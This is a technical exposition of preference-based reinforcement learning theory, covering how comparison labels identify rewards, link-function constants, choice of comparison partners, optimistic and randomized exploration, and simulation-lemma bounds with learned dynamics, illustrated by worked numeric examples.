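| A, then x | 0 + 1 | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| A, then y | 0 + 3 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| B, then x | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| B, then y | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 3 |

The learned model's reward for going to room A is off by 5, and its reward for each action there is off by 5 in the opposite direction. These errors cancel, so the model's returns are all correct and it predicts every comparison correctly. An agent that plans over both steps chooses B and then x, as it should. An agent that looked only at the first reward would go to A.

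Planning over whole episodes is safe because comparing policies requires only differences in return. The difference in value V(π) − V(π′) is the average of R(τ) − R(τ′) when τ is drawn from π and τ′ from π′. If the learned model's error on every such return difference is at most e, its error on V(π) − V(π′) is also at most e, provided that the averages are taken under the true dynamics.

The error in the table is an example of potential shaping. One gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every transition. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for the first and the last. Here Φ is 5 for room A and 0 elsewhere. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that very little else remains open if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.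 With unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping, with the same Φ in all starting states, and up to arbitrary values on transitions that the agent can never reach. (They work with infinite discounted trajectories, where the added term is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).)

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Neither do the rewards on unreachable transitions, as long as those transitions stay unreachable. If someone later moves the agent to an environment with different dynamics, it may reach them, and its reward there is whatever the fitting method happened to produce.

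Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of trajectory fragments can determine the reward of every possible transition if the judge will compare fragments of different lengths, including a single transition against an empty fragment with return 0. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally, so the comparisons can't determine that constant.

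### Why the judge's errors help

A judge who always picks the better trajectory reveals the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Wang and colleagues give an example with three final states, where the judge always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A risky action leads to the first or the third state with equal probability, and a safe action always leads to the second. If the states are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, the risky action has value −0.25 and the safe one is better. If they are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, the risky action has value 0.25 and is better. Both reward functions predict every label perfectly, so more labels would not show which is correct. The slope of this judge's link function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so κ is infinite.

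In a deterministic environment, the order of the trajectories would be enough, because the agent could aim for the top-ranked one. Where outcomes are random, the agent has to weigh a chance of something good against a chance of something bad, so it needs to know how much better one trajectory is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it can infer this from how often the judge makes errors. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons strictly more informative than noiseless ones, given unlimited data.

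The agent can only read sizes from error rates if it knows the link function. Wang and colleagues also construct a case where it does not. The first state beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. A logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight segments explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the risky action lead to the first state with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39. Its value is −0.024 under the logistic link and +0.005 under the other, while the safe action has value 0 under both, so the best action depends on the link. (The paper prints the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, but then the safe action is best in both cases.)

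A precision η, which multiplies the return difference inside the logistic curve, controls how noisy the judge is, with a larger η meaning fewer errors. The inverse slope at x becomes (2 + e^(ηx) + e^(−ηx))/η. When returns differ by up to 10, the largest inverse slope, κ, is 22,000 for η = 1, 48 for η = 0.2, and 401 for η = 0.01. By this measure a moderately unreliable judge is the easiest to learn from, because a very reliable judge gives the same answer for all large differences and a very unreliable one answers almost at random.

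### The Preference-to-Reward Interface

Most reinforcement learning algorithms expect numerical rewards. Wang and colleagues put a layer between such an algorithm and the judge, the Preference-to-Reward Interface, which turns comparisons into numbers. It starts by running a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀, and it keeps a set of reward functions that still fit the data. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface goes through these steps:

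1. If it has already answered for τ, it returns the same number.
2. If all the reward functions in the set nearly agree on R(τ) − R(τ₀), it returns the value from any one of them, without asking the judge.
3. Otherwise it has the judge compare τ with τ₀ m times, finds the return difference whose preference probability is closest to the observed win rate, and returns that. It then removes the reward functions that fit the enlarged data badly.

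Every return is measured relative to τ₀, so the undetermined constant drops out. The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards. Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm for finitely many states and actions does, if the error per trajectory is at most ε/(4H). It then needs about as many episodes as it would with true rewards. The number of labels grows with the complexity of the reward class, not with the number of episodes, because the interface stops collecting labels once the remaining reward functions agree.

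The main burden is collecting labels. The win rate over m comparisons has an error of order 1/√m, and inverting the link multiplies this error by κ. By the inequality in the proof, learning one return difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 134,000 repetitions of the same comparison if returns differ by at most 2. The proof treats the repetitions as independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice will tend to give the same answer.

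When the judge compares the immediate rewards of single steps, the total number of labels is of order H²S²A²κ²/ε², for S states and A actions. This is about 1.7 billion in the example where the bound of Xu and colleagues gave 800,000 comparisons. Comparing the two bounds is slightly unfair, because the interface works with any suitable learning algorithm and needs more labels as a result. Wang and colleagues also adapt one algorithm to use the preferences directly. When the judge compares whole trajectories, this makes the label count grow linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward class. The factor κ² remains in both versions.

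The fixed reference is also a weakness. As the agent improves, the rewards of its trajectories exceed that of the random τ₀ by more, so the comparisons move to the flat end of the curve when the agent needs to distinguish good trajectories from very good ones.

### Comparing single actions

One way to keep differences small is to compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues consider a judge who sees one state and two possible actions, and whose preference between them depends on the advantage function of the best policy. The advantage of an action is the change in return from taking it now and acting optimally from then on, compared with acting optimally throughout. It is never positive, and it is close to zero for any mistake that the agent can soon repair.

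The constant in the theorem is then κ_adv, the largest inverse slope for differences up to the worst possible advantage. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 2. Then κ could be e¹⁰⁰ for comparisons of whole trajectories, while κ_adv is 9.5 for comparisons of single actions.

The judge has to know how much each action would matter if the agent played perfectly afterwards. A person who could say this reliably would already know much of what the agent is trying to learn. The theorem does not cover labels from someone who imagines an average continuation or looks only at the immediate result. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of judge for data collected in advance and needs a separate set of comparisons for each step of the episode.

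### Avoiding the exponential

If returns differ by at most D, the linear link σ(x) = 1/2 + x/(2D) has a constant slope of 1/(2D), so κ is 2D, or 20 instead of 22,000 for D = 10. Novoseller and colleagues assume a link of this type. A linear link leads to wrong decisions if the judge follows the logistic curve. Suppose the judge compares every trajectory with one of return 0. A trajectory of return 3 wins 95% of the time, which the linear link with D = 10 translates into a return of 9.1. A trajectory of return 10 wins almost always and gets a return of 10. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5, more than a certain 3, but an agent using the linear link would choose the certain 3 because it values that return at 9.1.

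Keeping the logistic curve and choosing better comparison partners is more promising. Take two responses from a language model with rewards 10 and 9. Against a partner with reward 0, their chances of winning differ by 0.00008. Against a partner with reward 9, they differ by 0.23. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this into a lemma. Write y⋆ for the best response, y for the agent's response, y′ for the partner's, and R_max for the range of the rewards. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

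r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

so the conversion costs a factor proportional to the range instead of an exponential one.

The agent starts without a good partner, so the algorithm works in about R_max stages, each with a fixed partner policy. In each stage, the agent learns a policy that does nearly as well against the partner as the best policy would, and this policy becomes the next partner. A partner far below the best loses to the new policy by a clear margin, so each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount until the partner is good enough. The algorithm needs on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in a model whose preference probability is linear in known features of the pair. This linear model is used to bound the preference error, while the judge still follows the Bradley–Terry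 model. The factor R_max⁷ grows quickly, but it is smaller than the usual κ² once R_max exceeds about 7.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the point about partners. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters in three iterations, using a reward model as the judge. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87% in the second iteration to 91% in the third. When the partner was the initial model, the win rate rose only from 87% to 89%, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed. The full algorithm had a small advantage on held-out prompts, with a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier method whose bound is exponential and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration.

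*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives two examples, each with three actions, in which natural ways of choosing what to compare an action with fail. In one, the agent compares its action with one from a fixed reference policy, which nearly always picks an action with reward 0. The other two actions have rewards r_max and r_max − 2, and both beat it almost every time. With probability at least 1/64, the agent incurs regret of at least 0.01 per round for a number of rounds that can be exponential in r_max. In the other example, both actions come from the current policy, and the agent is uncertain how two actions compare with a third. It keeps comparing the two with each other, which gives no information about the third.

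These lower bounds apply to particular algorithms, not to every possible learner. The algorithm that Li and Yan propose compares an action from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it chooses the current policy for its uncertainty relative to the previous one. If the agent maximises reward with no penalty for moving away from its initial policy, the regret after N rounds is of order (A^1.5 · r_max^1.5 + A² · r_max)√N for A actions. This is polynomial in A, r_max and N, but for a language model A would be the number of possible responses, which is very large.

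Both papers prove their results for problems with one decision per episode, and Chen and colleagues name longer episodes as an open question. A good partner policy may not be enough in longer episodes, because two trajectories from the same policy can have very different returns by chance.

### Recovering the reward of each step

Trajectory-level labels cannot determine the reward of every step, as the two rooms show. They can still be enough to evaluate policies that the data do not contain. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, take a data set in which each trajectory comes with its total reward. They fit a reward function for single steps by least squares, so that its sums match the totals. For any policy, the error of the value computed from this function is at most of order

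H^1.5 · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ)/n)

for n trajectories and a class of |𝓡| reward functions, when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The coefficient C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state, at a given step, and how often the data do.

C is defined over single steps, so it can be much smaller than the same ratio for whole trajectories. Suppose there is one state per step, and the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 20 steps. Each action appears half of the time, so C is 2. A particular sequence of actions appears in about one trajectory in a million, so the ratio for whole trajectories is about a million. Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences under the Bradley–Terry model.

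Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how much more data is needed when each trajectory has a single label instead of a reward at every step. If the label is the total reward, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and coverage is good, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. The known lower bound for data with a reward at every step is of order H³/ε². The extra factor of H is unavoidable even with deterministic dynamics and two actions. With preferences in place of total rewards, the main term has the same dependence on H, multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model for returns between 0 and H. The theorem treats these constants as fixed, so its stated dependence on H leaves out the effect of the logistic curve flattening at large return differences.

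All of this assumes that the return is a sum. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, because almost all of them fail and a failure doesn't reveal which step caused it. They measure the difficulty with a coefficient that compares how much two reward functions differ step by step with how much their outcomes differ. They write it as κ_μ(σ), but it is unrelated to the inverse slope. For ordinary sums, the coefficient is infinite if the class contains both reward functions from the two-room example, because they differ at single steps but agree on every return.

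In practice, labels for single steps can help a lot. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares reward models trained on the same solutions to mathematics problems, with labels either for each step or for the whole solution. Step labels gave clearly better models at every amount of data. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from the training algorithms and not from a lack of information in the labels. The type of task may also matter, since a mathematical solution is correct only if all its steps are. This is closer to the case that needs 2ᴴ trajectories than to a sum of rewards.

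## Choosing policies so that reward error bounds regret

The rule for choosing policies must bound the regret in each episode in terms of a reward error that the episode's label helps reduce. If the agent knows the dynamics, as we assume for now, it can compute the average return of any policy under any reward model, and its only source of error is the reward model.

### Optimism

Take numerical feedback first, where the agent can bound the error in each policy's value separately. Let V̂ₙ(π) be the estimated value of π in episode n, and let uₙ(π) be its confidence width. An optimistic agent runs the policy πₙ with the highest V̂ₙ(π) + uₙ(π), which is the highest value that the data still allow. If π⋆ is the best policy, then

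V⋆ ≤ V̂ₙ(π⋆) + uₙ(π⋆) ≤ V̂ₙ(πₙ) + uₙ(πₙ) ≤ V(πₙ) + 2uₙ(πₙ)

The outer inequalities hold because every estimate is within its width of the true value. The middle one holds because πₙ has the highest optimistic value. The regret of the episode is therefore at most 2uₙ(πₙ), so πₙ is nearly optimal when uₙ(πₙ) is small. When this width is large, the agent may lose a lot, but it also learns a lot about πₙ from the episode.

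A greedy agent runs the policy with the highest V̂ₙ(π). The same steps bound its regret by uₙ(π⋆) + uₙ(πₙ). This bound is much less useful because the agent may never run π⋆ or a similar policy, so the width uₙ(π⋆) may never shrink.

### The comparison partner

Comparisons determine returns only up to a constant, so they give a confidence width for the difference between two policies' values but not for the value of a single policy. Let uₙ(π, π′) be the confidence width of the estimated V(π) − V(π′). For linear rewards, it is 2κβₙ times the norm of φ(π) − φ(π′) with respect to Vₙ⁻¹, where φ(π) is the average of the features over the trajectories of π.

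Suppose the agent has already settled on a partner π′ₙ, for instance its policy from the previous episode. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic lead over this partner, V̂ₙ(π) − V̂ₙ(π′ₙ) + uₙ(π, π′ₙ). The three steps above now give

V⋆ − V(π′ₙ) ≤ V(πₙ) − V(π′ₙ) + 2uₙ(πₙ, π′ₙ)

The value of the partner π′ₙ cancels, and the regret of πₙ is at most 2uₙ(πₙ, π′ₙ). If the judge compares a trajectory from πₙ with one from π′ₙ, the label provides information about the difference in value between these two policies.

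Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the regret in a way that also covers agents that are not always optimistic. Let Ṽ be the value under whatever reward model the agent plans with. Then V⋆ − V(πₙ) is the sum of two terms:

- Optimism term: (V⋆ − V(π′ₙ)) − (Ṽ(πₙ) − Ṽ(π′ₙ))
- Estimation term: (Ṽ(πₙ) − Ṽ(π′ₙ)) − (V(πₙ) − V(π′ₙ))

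The optimism term is zero or negative if the planned lead over the partner is at least the best policy's true lead. The estimation term is at most a multiple of the width.

The judge sees two random trajectories rather than the policies' averages, so the proof must also relate the width for the averages to the widths for trajectories. The width for the averages is at most the expected width over pairs of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that the sum of these expected widths over episodes is at most twice the sum of the widths for the pairs that actually occurred, plus a logarithmic term.

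### Three delivery routes

A robot can deliver parcels by the street, the park or the tunnel. Each route is a policy that always produces the same trajectory. The judge has compared the park with the street 100 times and the tunnel with the park four times. To keep the arithmetic simple, we take the width for each compared pair to be one over the square root of its number of comparisons, which gives 0.1 and 0.5, although real multipliers are much larger. Nobody has compared the tunnel with the street, so the width for that pair combines the other two, √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51.

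| Difference in return | Estimate | Width | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park minus street | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Tunnel minus park | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tunnel minus street | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

The tunnel is the best route, but the park has the highest estimated reward. A greedy robot takes the park and incurs a regret of 0.25 per episode. If it compares each route with the one chosen by its previous policy, it keeps comparing the park with itself and learns nothing about the rewards.

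An optimistic robot with the park as partner gives the street a score of −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, the park 0, and the tunnel −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. It takes the tunnel and has no regret. The data also allow the tunnel to be 0.6 worse than the park. In that case the robot would lose 0.6, which is within the guaranteed limit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. After 12 more comparisons, the width would be 0.25. If the estimate were close to −0.6 by then, the tunnel's score would be about −0.35 and the robot would go back to the park.

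### Optimism with the wrong comparison

The proof fails if the agent computes optimistic leads over one policy but asks the judge for comparisons against another. This mismatch causes the agent in Li and Yan's example to keep comparing the same two actions. VPO, an algorithm for training language models, has this mismatch because it measures uncertainty relative to a fixed calibration policy but draws both responses from the current policy.

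Suppose the robot did the same with the street as its calibration policy. The scores are 0 for the street, 0.4 for the park and 0.61 for the tunnel, so it takes the tunnel. It then compares one tunnel trip with another, which changes no width, so it takes the tunnel in every later episode. With the true returns in the table this happens to be harmless, but if the tunnel were 0.6 worse than the park, the robot would lose 0.6 per episode forever.

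The policies in Li and Yan's example are random. One action has reward 1 and two others have reward 0, and the calibration policy mostly picks the action with reward 1. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty of strength c for moving away from a reference policy. Let r_max be the largest reward that the agent considers possible. If r_max/c is at least 3, then with probability at least 0.16, VPO falls short of the best policy by at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(r_max/c)/2. For r_max/c = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

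The trouble can start in the first round, where the two sampled responses miss the good action with probability 4/9. The data are then still consistent with the other actions being better than it by r_max. The next policy picks the good action with probability at most exp(−r_max/c), so the comparison that would correct the mistake almost never takes place. Weak penalties (small c) make this worse. Li and Yan mention values of 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI. With r_max = 1 and c = 0.02, the bad phase could last more than 10²¹ rounds.

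Drawing the second response from the calibration policy removes the mismatch, so the one-episode argument works again. But if the calibration policy is fixed and weak, the agent beats it almost every time and the comparisons are uninformative, as in Li and Yan's other example. Li and Yan avoid both problems by comparing each policy with the one before it. With the penalty, this method's regret grows as N^((c+1)/(c+2)), which is N^0.505 for c = 0.02.

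The objection is thus aimed at the way these algorithms pick comparisons, not at optimism itself.

### The widest pair of plausible policies

The agent can also choose both policies at once. Pacchiano and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Keep a policy π if no other policy is clearly better, that is, if V̂ₙ(π) − V̂ₙ(π″) + uₙ(π, π″) is at least zero for every policy π″.
2. Among the policies kept, run the pair with the largest width.
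3. Have the judge compare the two trajectories, and refit the reward model.

The best policy π⋆ always stays in the set, because its true value is at least that of any other policy and the estimated difference is off by at most the width. For any policy π in the set, the estimated shortfall against π⋆ is at most uₙ(π⋆, π), because step 1 would otherwise have removed π. The estimate is off by at most the same amount, so the regret of π is at most 2uₙ(π⋆, π). Since π⋆ is also in the set, uₙ(π⋆, π) is no larger than the width of the chosen pair. Both policies in the pair therefore have regret of at most twice the width that their comparison will reduce.

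In the delivery example, Step 1 eliminates the street because −0.3 + 0.1 is negative. The robot then compares the tunnel with the park, at an average regret of 0.125. Without Step 1, the robot would choose the pair with the widest uncertainty, which is the tunnel and the street, and would run the street even though it is the worst of the three routes.

The total regret is of order κd√N, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of trajectory features. The constants are again large. In the earlier example with ten features, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than a hundred million episodes. (Anyone who implements the method should also check the multiplier of the width. The published algorithm uses 2κβₙ plus a term for the randomness of trajectories, but the lemma that keeps the best policy in the set needs 4κβₙ plus that term.)

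*Human-in-the-loop* uses the same construction with preference probabilities in place of returns. A policy stays in the set if its predicted probability of beating every other policy, plus the width, is at least one half. Regret measures how far the best policy's probability of beating each of the two policies exceeds one half, so the proof never inverts the link function. With known dynamics, the regret is of order √(D · N · log(𝒩/δ)), where 𝒩 is the covering number and D the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions. The constant κ does not appear, but for a logistic judge the paper's bound on D grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes, which is large when preferences reach the flat ends of the curve.

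The paper also lets the agent run n policies per episode and receive labels for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For the same total number of trajectories, this improves the preference part of the bound by a factor of √n.

Neither algorithm is practical to run. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are more than 10¹²⁰ deterministic policies, even if the action depends only on the current state and step. Ordinary planning avoids listing them by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state regardless of how the agent got there. This does not work for maximising a width, because the best action can depend on earlier steps. Suppose the first two steps each add +1 or −1 to a feature difference. The width depends on the size of the total, so the more informative second step is the one with the same sign as the first. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues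 note that maximising such a width over policies is known to be intractable even with finitely many states and actions.

### Adding noise to the reward

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* replaces the width with random noise. In each episode, the agent fits the reward weights θ̂ₙ and draws noisy weights θ̃ₙ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ₙ and covariance σ²Σₙ⁻¹. The matrix Σₙ records the feature differences of the compared trajectories, much as Vₙ does. The agent then plans as if the reward of each step were ⟨φ(s, a), θ̃ₙ⟩.

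The return is still a sum over steps when the weights are noisy, so dynamic programming still works. The noise also reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories. It changes the return difference between τ and τ′ by a random amount whose standard deviation is σ times the norm of φ(τ) − φ(τ′) with respect to Σₙ⁻¹, which is proportional to the confidence width. If the data contain little information about how a policy compares with the partner, that policy will sometimes get a large random bonus, and the agent will then try it.

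The agent chose the comparison policy, its previous policy, before drawing the new noise, so the policy and the noise are independent given the past. The proof uses this independence to show that the noisy model is optimistic with at least a constant probability.

The algorithm also learns the dynamics, in environments whose transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features of the state and action. The sum of both policies' regrets is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

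ε√d · N + d³H^2.5 γ√N + d^8.5 H^5.5 γ³, with γ = √(κ + B²)

where B limits the length of the weights and ε is a threshold for asking the judge. This was the first algorithm for preference feedback with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time. The guarantee is of little use as a forecast, though. Twenty states and four actions give d = 80, and with H = 10 the last term alone exceeds 10²¹.

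The threshold ε reduces the number of labels the agent needs. Before asking the judge, the agent draws pairs of noisy weights and checks how much their estimates of the return difference between the two trajectories differ on average. If this average is at most ε, the agent skips the question. The width is then small, so skipping adds at most about ε√d to the regret in that episode. The number of labels is of order d⁴γ⁴/ε². With ε = N^(−b), for b up to 1/2, regret grows as N^(1−b) and the number of labels as N^(2b). A known lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off in its dependence on N. For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a million labels, and b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 labels.

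For nonlinear rewards, the paper instead draws a complete reward function from the posterior distribution. Given the data so far, the drawn function and the true one have the same distribution, and the data determine the partner. The planned lead over the partner therefore equals, on average, the best policy's true lead, so the optimism term has mean zero. This argument bounds only Bayesian regret and requires a correct prior and exact posterior sampling.

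### Exploring with any planner

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend the use of noise to environments with arbitrary dynamics. They assume a planning oracle, a procedure that takes any reward weights and returns, with high probability, a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best one for those weights. Such procedures exist for environments with finitely many states and for those with linear dynamics. For harder problems they suggest PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that usually works well but generally lacks this guarantee.

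Their proof shows how often random weights are optimistic. For weights θ, let Δ(θ) be the largest lead that any policy has over the partner. Δ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of θ, so it reaches its highest value over the confidence ellipsoid at some point on the boundary. By convexity, Δ is at least as high everywhere beyond the plane tangent to the ellipsoid at that point. A normal draw with the shape of the ellipsoid lands beyond this plane with probability 0.16, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1. (The paper uses a looser figure of 0.086.) The true weights lie inside the ellipsoid, so the planned lead is at least as large as the best policy's true lead with at least this probability.

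The robot example can serve as a check. With the park as partner, the sampled lead of the tunnel has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. It is at least the true lead of 0.25 with probability 0.18. The robot tries the tunnel when the sampled lead is above zero, which happens with probability 0.34.

In episodes where the draw is not optimistic, the proof bounds the loss by the width that an optimistic draw would have produced. The average width given optimism is at most the overall average width divided by the probability of optimism, so this step multiplies the bound by a constant of about 12.

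The average regret of the two policies is of order √(κd³N), up to logarithmic factors, compared with κd√N for Pacchiano and colleagues. The improvement from κ to √κ comes from a tighter confidence set, which an optimistic method could also use. The noise multiplies the bound by √d, because a random draw in d dimensions typically lands about √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the ellipsoid. The new bound is smaller when κ exceeds d. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the factor multiplying √N is about 4,700 in the new bound and 220,000 in the earlier one.

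If only the final policy matters, the agent can draw its weights around zero instead of around the estimate. It then explores without trying to earn reward, so its regret may grow linearly with N. But the final policy, computed from the average of its estimates, is within order √(κd³/N) of the best.

Waiting for a judge to answer after every episode slows training, so a second version of the algorithm collects unlabeled pairs of trajectories in batches. A batch ends when the determinant of the matrix of feature differences, which measures how much information labels would provide, has grown by a factor of 1 + C. The algorithm then selects the most informative pairs for labeling one at a time, and stops early if the selected pairs already provide as much information as the whole batch. Batching raises the regret bound by only a constant factor. With d = 10, C = 1, trajectory features of length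 at most 1 and 10,000 episodes, there are at most about 100 batches, and several people can label a batch in parallel. In the worst case, regret of order √N still requires a number of labels proportional to N.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simple simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, with PPO as the planner and labels computed from the task's true reward instead of human judgments. All versions came close to the performance of PPO trained on the true reward. The version that selects its pairs reached the highest reward and used far fewer labels than the others.

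### A confidence set for language models

Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses the confidence set the other way round, to make the language model cautious. The set is a likelihood-based version space like the one of Pace and colleagues. In each episode, the previous policy serves as the partner, and the algorithm computes two new policies:

- An "enhancer" policy, which maximises the uncertainty of its feature difference from the partner. The judge compares a response from the enhancer with one from the partner.
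- The main policy, which maximises its lead over the partner under the least favourable reward model in the set.

Choosing the partner itself as the main policy would give a lead of zero under every reward model, so the main policy's worst-case lead is never negative. As long as the true reward is in the set, each main policy is therefore at least as good as the one before it, a guarantee that no optimistic method offers.

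Caution alone would not bound the regret. By the same reasoning as before, the main policy's regret is at most 2uₙ(π⋆, π′ₙ), twice the width of the best policy relative to the partner. The main policy might never produce anything like π⋆, so its data might not reduce this width. The enhancer is the policy with the largest width relative to the partner, so its width is at least that of π⋆. Comparing the enhancer with the partner reduces the enhancer's width.

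With the park as partner, the worst-case leads are −0.4 for the street, 0 for the park and −0.7 for the tunnel. The main policy stays with the park, while the enhancer takes the tunnel. Once the judge has compared the park and the tunnel more than 16 times and the estimate has settled near the true 0.25, the tunnel's worst-case lead becomes positive and the main policy switches to the tunnel.

Jia proves regret of order κd√N, up to logarithmic factors, when the reward model scores a whole response using d features. If it scores each token with separate weights for each position, the bound is κdH^1.5√N, where the factor H^1.5 is about 11,000 for a response of 500 tokens. These bounds count only the main policy's responses and not the enhancer's, although a person has to read those too and they may be bad. This omission matters little when paid annotators read the responses in a training run,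 but a great deal when the judge is a customer or the trajectory is a real delivery.

Finding the enhancer exactly also requires maximising a width over all policies, the same computation that made the pair methods impractical. Jia therefore gives a separate practical version that works on batches of prompts. This version outperformed existing preference-optimisation methods on five benchmarks, but the regret theorems apply to the exact version.

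## Adding learned dynamics, and where Lipschitz continuity is needed

So far the agent has known how the environment responds to its actions, but usually it has to learn this too. Let the next state be g(s, a) plus random noise, where g is an unknown function. Each transition is a noisy numerical observation of g, so the Chowdhury–Gopalan width applies directly, one state coordinate at a time. In episode n, the agent has an estimate ĝₙ of g whose error at any state and action is at most βₙ · wₙ(s, a), with high probability.

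### Correct rewards on the wrong trajectory

An agent with a perfect reward model can still choose badly if its dynamics model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's reward model correctly assigns 1 to reaching the customer and −1 to falling into the canal, but its dynamics model wrongly predicts that the wheels will grip on a wet towpath. The robot takes the bend at full speed, expecting a return of 1, but slides into the canal and gets −1. The reward model scores the predicted and actual trajectories correctly, yet the robot loses 2 compared with slowing down, which would have earned 1.

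The earlier bounds compare the learned reward with the true reward on the same trajectory. When the agent plans in a learned dynamics model, the analysis must also bound the difference between the trajectories the model predicts for a policy and those the policy produces in the real environment.

### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy π and a reward function. Let V(π) be the average return in the real environment and V̂(π) the average return in the learned model. Now consider hybrid trajectories that follow the learned model for the first h transitions and the real environment from then on, and let V_h be their average return. With h = 0 they are entirely real, so V₀ = V(π). With h = H they are entirely imagined, so V_H = V̂(π). The gap is therefore a sum of H small changes:

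V̂(π) − V(π) = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_H − V_{H−1})

Take the change from V_h to V_{h+1}. Both sets of trajectories follow the learned model as far as the state s_h, and both follow the real environment after the next transition. They differ only in that one transition. Write F(s′) for the future value of the next state s′, the average return that π collects in the real environment from s′ onwards. Then

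V̂(π) − V(π) = Σ_h average of [F(ĝₙ(s_h, a_h) + noise) − F(g(s_h, a_h) + noise)]

where the average is over imagined states and actions. (F also depends on the number of steps left.) This identity is the simulation lemma, and Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use it in this form. It holds without any smoothness assumption. If we build the hybrids the other way round, with the real environment first and the model afterwards, we get a second version. It averages over real states and uses the future value in the model.

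To get a bound, we need to know how sharply future value depends on the next state. Suppose that shifting the predicted next state by x changes the average future value by at most M · x. Then

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ M · Σ_h average of βₙwₙ(s_h, a_h)

If the prediction is off by 1 cm at each of ten steps and M is 0.2 per cm, the value is off by at most 2. The main difficulty is finding an M that is not extremely large.

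### Reward widths at imagined states

An optimistic agent adds a bonus for uncertainty. The planner of Nabail and colleagues scores a policy by its estimated rewards over the planned steps plus an estimated value for what comes afterwards. It then adds multiples of three widths, for the reward, the dynamics and the value estimate, and evaluates all of these terms at imagined states. A regret proof has to give a bound in terms of widths at real states, because the agent collects data only at the states it visits. If the robot keeps imagining an arrival that never happens, that arrival is never included in a comparison, and the reward's width there can stay large.

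Sukhija and colleagues convert one into the other by applying the simulation lemma to the width, which works because a width is a bounded, non-negative function of state and action, just like a reward. They do this for the dynamics width with a known reward, but the same steps work with a learned reward. To keep the steps short, we assume the planner looks ahead to the end of the episode, so it needs no value estimate. Let b be the multiplier of the reward width, and let λ be Mβₙ, with M large enough to cover the reward and both widths. Let Rₙ and Dₙ be the average sums of the reward widths and the dynamics widths along the real trajectories of the chosen policy πₙ.

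1. By optimism, V⋆ is at most the planner's score for πₙ, which is the imagined estimated return plus b times the imagined reward widths plus λ times the imagined dynamics widths.
2. The estimated reward exceeds the true one by at most b times its width, so the score is at most the imagined true return plus 2b times the imagined reward widths plus λ times the imagined dynamics widths.
3. Moving each of these three sums from imagined to real trajectories costs at most λDₙ, times the factor in front of the sum.

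Adding everything up gives

regret of the episode ≤ 2b · Rₙ + (2λ + 2bλ + λ²) · Dₙ

The term 2bλDₙ accounts for how dynamics error distorts the reward bonus. It remains even if Rₙ is zero, because the agent may know the reward perfectly everywhere it goes and still pursue a bonus somewhere it reaches only in its model. With a known reward, b is zero and the bound reduces to the one that Sukhija and colleagues prove.

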